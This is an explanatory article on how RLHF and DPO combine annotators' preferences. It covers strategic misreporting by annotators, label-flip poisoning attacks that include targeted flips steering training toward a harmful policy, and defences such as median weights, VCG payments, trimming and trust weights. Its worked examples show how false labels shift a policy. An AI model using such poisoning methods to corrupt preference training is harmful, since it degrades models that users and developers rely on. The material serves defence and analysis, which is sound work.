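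Personal rewards are also more exposed to wrong labels. If a user answers 30 questions and 20% of the labels are flipped, about six are wrong. No answers from other people balance them, so the system may mistake careless answers for an unusual taste.

Satisfying annotators' preferences does not make a policy truthful or safe. If 20% of annotators believe a false answer to a factual question, a proportional policy would give that answer 20% of the time, even to people who know it is false. Requiring stochastic dominance would not lower that rate, because the people who believe the answer would count as worse off. Tuning for the worst-served group could give most of the weight to people who dislike refusals, and tuning for the average fails when most annotators are wrong. Truth and safety need a standard that does not depend on preferences, such as expert labels or a program that checks answers.

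The case for separate policies is strongest on matters of taste. Length was the most common cause of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, and nobody is harmed if one user gets short answers and another gets long ones. In the earlier example about summaries, the average reward is 1.33 with the best single length and 3 when each person gets their preferred length.

A shared policy also requires someone to decide whose preferences count and by how much. Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting one reward hides this decision by presenting it as statistical estimation. Shirali and colleagues, who favour the average, see the choice of target as a social and policy question, not a purely technical one. They add that nobody should take the resulting policy as a statement of what the population wants.

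Developers can combine the two approaches by setting shared limits on truth and safety and personalising only among responses that meet them. The experiments above measured preferences and task performance, so it is unclear how much personalisation without such limits would reduce safety or accuracy. People may also disagree about what the limits should cover. Most would probably accept a user's choice of tone, but some may see a one-sided answer on abortion as a matter of taste and others as a failure of accuracy.

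## What happens when some labels are wrong on purpose?

Annotators who know how a developer combines their comparisons can sometimes get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. Outsiders with access to the data can also reverse labels, either to damage the policy or to steer it towards their own goal. These problems need different remedies. Annotators may answer honestly if lying would not get them a policy they like better. Outsiders who want to damage the policy have no such reason to be honest, so the developer can only limit the harm that each false label does.

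### How a false ranking can pay

Suppose five annotators judge responses A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A standard reward model orders responses by Borda count, which here gives a response 2 points for each first place and 1 point for each second place. A therefore beats B by 8 points to 7.

If the two who prefer B report B, C, A instead, B wins by 7 to 6. They answer falsely only when they compare A with C. The next table shows the effect on a tuned policy, assuming that all pairs are equally common, β is 0.5 and the reference policy gives each response a third of the time.

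| Reports | Points for A, B, C | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8, 7, 0 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| The two who prefer B rank A last | 6, 7, 2 | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| Both groups rank their rival last | 6, 4, 5 | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The lie doubles B's share. If the other three annotators retaliate by reporting the ranking A, C, B, then A leads again, but the policy gives C 30% of the time even though all five annotators consider it the worst response.

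Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda count, and conclude that RLHF gives annotators a reason to misreport. To act on that reason, an annotator needs some knowledge of how others will answer. If only one annotator lied, the result would be a tie at 7 points each.

Some other rules are unaffected by this particular lie. Nash learning would choose A with or without it, and the proportional method from the previous section would give A 60% of the time and B 40% in both cases. But Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem from the 1970s rules out a general solution. As *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) explains, with three or more options, broad classes of voting rules can be manipulated unless a single voter decides the outcome. The theorem does not establish how hard that manipulation is.

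Fitting a separate reward to each annotator and averaging the results does not remove the incentive to mislabel either. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two features. Response A scores ½ on both features, and response B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. The first annotator values only the first feature and the other values only the second, so A has a total reward of 1 and B has ¾. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, A's total falls to ½ and B wins. The first annotator's true reward then rises from ½ to ¾, and the other annotator's falls from ½ to 0.

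Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that max-min tuning is open to manipulation too. They also construct a case in which one strategic annotator among many lowers the average reward from near its maximum to near zero by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. These proofs show that an annotator can gain by lying, but not how often annotators lie.

### What honesty costs

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average reward (20% with five annotators), even with unlimited data.

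The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed responses. Those two responses may be worthless to everyone. Following one annotator can also give a poor result. Suppose there are five annotators, and the one the method follows values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, with an average reward of 0.2, although B would average almost 1. Choosing the deciding annotator at random does not avoid the problem. If each of the five has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and all five value a compromise at 0.99, a randomly chosen favourite averages only 0.2.

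Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by assuming more about the problem. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a list of feature weights to each annotator's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

When people's weights are combined by taking the median, exaggerating doesn't help. Suppose five people's weights for length are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4. If the last person reports 40 instead of 4, the average rises from 0.4 to 7.6, but the median stays at 0. That person could move the median only by reporting a weight below 0, which would move it further from 4.

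Because the weights are estimates, a small incentive to lie remains. The most an annotator can gain is proportional to √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the bound. The policy's shortfall from the best average reward is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

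again leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. More annotators shrink the first term but enlarge the second. To keep the second term constant when the number of annotators doubles, each one must give four times as many comparisons, which is eight times as many in total.

The method requires a record of who gave each comparison, and rewards must be weighted sums of known features. It also assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently, such as making answers more thorough without making them longer. Whether it converges to the best average depends on how close the median weight is to the average weight. The median discounts very strong preferences, whether they are exaggerated or sincere. In the student-aid example, the median effect of showing the grant information is −1, but the average is +1.2.

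Developers can also use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss that their report causes others. In the example with two features, the liar would gain ¼ from switching the policy to B but would pay ½, the reward that the other annotator would lose. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) proves that this works with comparisons, up to the error in the learned preferences, if each person answers more than d(d + 1)/2 questions, where d is the number of features. For 10 features, each person would need to answer at least 56 questions.

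*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) tested a payment scheme on Llama-2 7B, with one party that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted humorous ones. The parties could gain by misreporting when there were no payments, but once payments were added, each party always did best by reporting honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical. Charging annotators would also reverse the usual arrangement, in which developers pay them.

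### How much damage can reversed labels do?

Payments and medians are no help against an outsider who reverses labels after annotators have given them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, derive limits on the damage for a simple class of policies. A log-linear policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ · features), where θ is a list of adjustable weights. Let v be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and let Δ be the policy's implied reward gap in favour of the chosen response. The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines the next training step, is then

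with the original label: −β σ(−Δ) v

with the label reversed: +β σ(Δ) v

Since σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) add up to 1, reversing the label always changes the gradient by βv. In the running example, the weights are 0.1 for a label for A and 0.9 for a label for B. If the policy favors neither response, both weights are 0.5. The size of the change depends only on how different the two responses are, so a developer can calculate it before training without knowing which labels are false.

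This gives a limit on the total damage. If the data contain N pairs and an attacker reverses at most K labels, the average gradient shifts by at most

S = (sum of the K largest values of β‖v‖) / N

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A constant push moves a spring only a limited distance, and the same holds for the policy's weights if the loss curves upwards enough. If its curvature is at least μ, the weights end up within S/μ of where clean labels would have taken them. When the feature vectors have a length of at most 1, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most ½(S/μ)². The proof assumes that training stays within a bounded region, because the DPO loss flattens out at large gaps. Even there, μ can be very small, which makes the limit loose.

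Yang and colleagues propose removing the K pairs with the largest β‖v‖ before training. Reversing a pair's label does not change this score, so an attacker cannot hide a pair that way. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 1, the rest have a score of 0.2, and an attacker reverses up to 100 labels. Under ordinary DPO, this shifts the average gradient by at most 0.1. Trimming the 100 pairs with a score of 1 limits the shift from the remaining false labels to 100 × 0.2/900, or about 0.022. But removing those pairs, which may have been honest, can itself shift the gradient by up to 0.12. The two limits for trimming always add up to more than the limit for ordinary DPO, so the worst-case guarantee alone is no reason to trim. Trimming helps if removing the pairs shifts the gradient much less than the worst case allows.

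### Losses built for random flips

Yang and colleagues also compared defences on 160,000 pairs from SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments. They reversed 30% of the labels either at random, on the pairs with the highest scores, or in a pattern chosen to steer training towards a particular harmful policy. The next table shows the KL divergence from a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, so lower is better. Some versions add a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values.

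| Method | No flips | Random | Highest scores | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Debiased DPO, given the flip rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, a distributionally robust method | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

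Debiased DPO corrects for random flips. When the flips were random, it ended up a quarter as far from the clean policy as DPO did, but when they were targeted, it ended up almost four times as far away. A likely reason is that reversing a label changes the gradient by βv/(1 − 2ε) under the debiased loss, which at a flip rate of 30% is 2.5 times the change under DPO. The correction cancels the effect of flips spread evenly across the data, but it amplifies the effect of flips that all push in one direction.

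Trimming worked well when the attack reversed labels on exactly the pairs it removed. Against the targeted attack, trimming alone did slightly worse than no defence, because only 42% of the reversed labels were among the removed pairs. Under that attack, the penalty lowered the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowered it further to 0.118. WDPO had the best score under the targeted attack but nearly the same score with no attack, probably because it keeps the policy close to its starting point whatever the labels are.

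Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. They also note that the divergence measures distance from the clean policy, not the quality of the responses, and that the ranking of methods may change with the attack and the features. In a smaller test with 5% of labels reversed, every version with a penalty did worse than ordinary DPO.

The guarantees also require an upper limit on the number of false labels, which a developer rarely knows. They don't hold if the limit is too low, but a limit that is too high means discarding good data. When the researchers trimmed 30% of a clean dataset, the divergence rose from 0 to 0.018.

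The proofs also do not cover neural networks, where the effect of reversing a label changes during training. In a preliminary test with a very small network and 30% of labels reversed, trimming with a penalty had a divergence of 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.213 for DPO.

### Learning whom to trust

If the data record who gave each label, a method can look for annotators who are consistently wrong. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, fit one shared reward together with a trust weight t for each annotator:

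P(annotator chooses A over B) = σ( t · (reward of A − reward of B) )

The weight t works like the choice sharpness κ, except that it can be negative. Training raises t for annotators whose labels agree with the shared reward and moves it towards zero for those who answer at random, since their labels carry no information about the reward. For annotators who consistently contradict the reward, t becomes negative and the method reverses their labels, which makes them as informative as those of honest annotators.

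We cannot tell from the labels alone which group of annotators is lying. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so three honest annotators and one liar look the same as three liars and one honest annotator. Hosseini and colleagues side with the majority by starting with equal trust in every annotator and equal rewards for all behaviour, so that the first updates follow the larger group.

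In simulations with three honest annotators and one hostile one, this start led to the right reward in all 200 runs, while a large random start did so in 36% of runs. With one honest annotator and three hostile ones, this start never led to the right reward. Across all mixtures of ten honest, random and hostile annotators, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when honest annotators outnumbered hostile ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal.

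The researchers then trained simulated robots with four simulated annotators, one of whom always favoured the worse behaviour. Each annotator judged different pairs, so the method could not compare their answers to the same question. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the policy succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. RIME, which filters individual labels, reached roughly half that success rate, and PEBBLE, which has no defence against wrong labels, stayed near zero. On a running task, the method scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570. The differences were smaller when the fourth annotator answered at random instead of always favouring the worse behaviour.

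On a walking task with 500 comparisons, a group of two honest, two random and one hostile annotator produced a score of 533, while two honest and three random annotators produced 263. The hostile annotator was more useful than a random one in three of four such tests, but the advantage had largely disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. In separate simulations, when annotators lied only some of the time, the method ignored their labels instead of reversing them.

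### A hostile annotator or an honest minority?

These tests assume that everyone should want the same thing. Suppose one annotator sincerely has the opposite rewards to everyone else. Using the majority's rewards, that person chooses A over B with probability σ(reward of B − reward of A). A hostile annotator who shares the majority's rewards but reverses every answer chooses A with the same probability. Collecting more comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the two, and neither can repeating questions, because both annotators are equally consistent.

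A negative trust weight harms an honest minority more than discarding its labels would. In the earlier example with a firm minority of one in ten, a negative weight would raise A's share from 90% to 100%, because the minority's answers would count as votes for A. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method suits only annotators who share an objective and could otherwise override valid minority preferences.

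Partial agreement can help distinguish annotators with unusual tastes from those who lie. Someone with unusual tastes will probably still prefer correct arithmetic to wrong arithmetic, while someone who reverses every answer will not. But a single trust weight per annotator cannot represent this difference, and a careful attacker could answer the easy questions honestly and lie only about the target. Strategic annotators are even harder to classify because their lies can serve a sincere preference. In the opening example, the two who lied about C really did prefer B.

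Outside information can settle some cases:

- Questions with a known answer test honesty and care where taste plays no part. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a related check, in which users compare responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Someone who sincerely likes the weaker model's style would fail it.
- A few comparisons from trusted people, or measured results on the task, can show which direction of the shared reward is right, even if most annotators are hostile. Hosseini and colleagues leave such external anchors to future work.
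- A protected copy of the original answers reveals whether someone changed them later. Without one, the developer can put the question to the annotator again, but should not show the recorded label, since many people defend a choice they never made.
- Account records can show whether many apparent dissenters are one person.

None of this can prove that an unusual taste is sincere. On questions of taste, it is safer to limit each person's influence, as the median does, than to reverse anyone's labels, because the developer does not have to guess people's motives.
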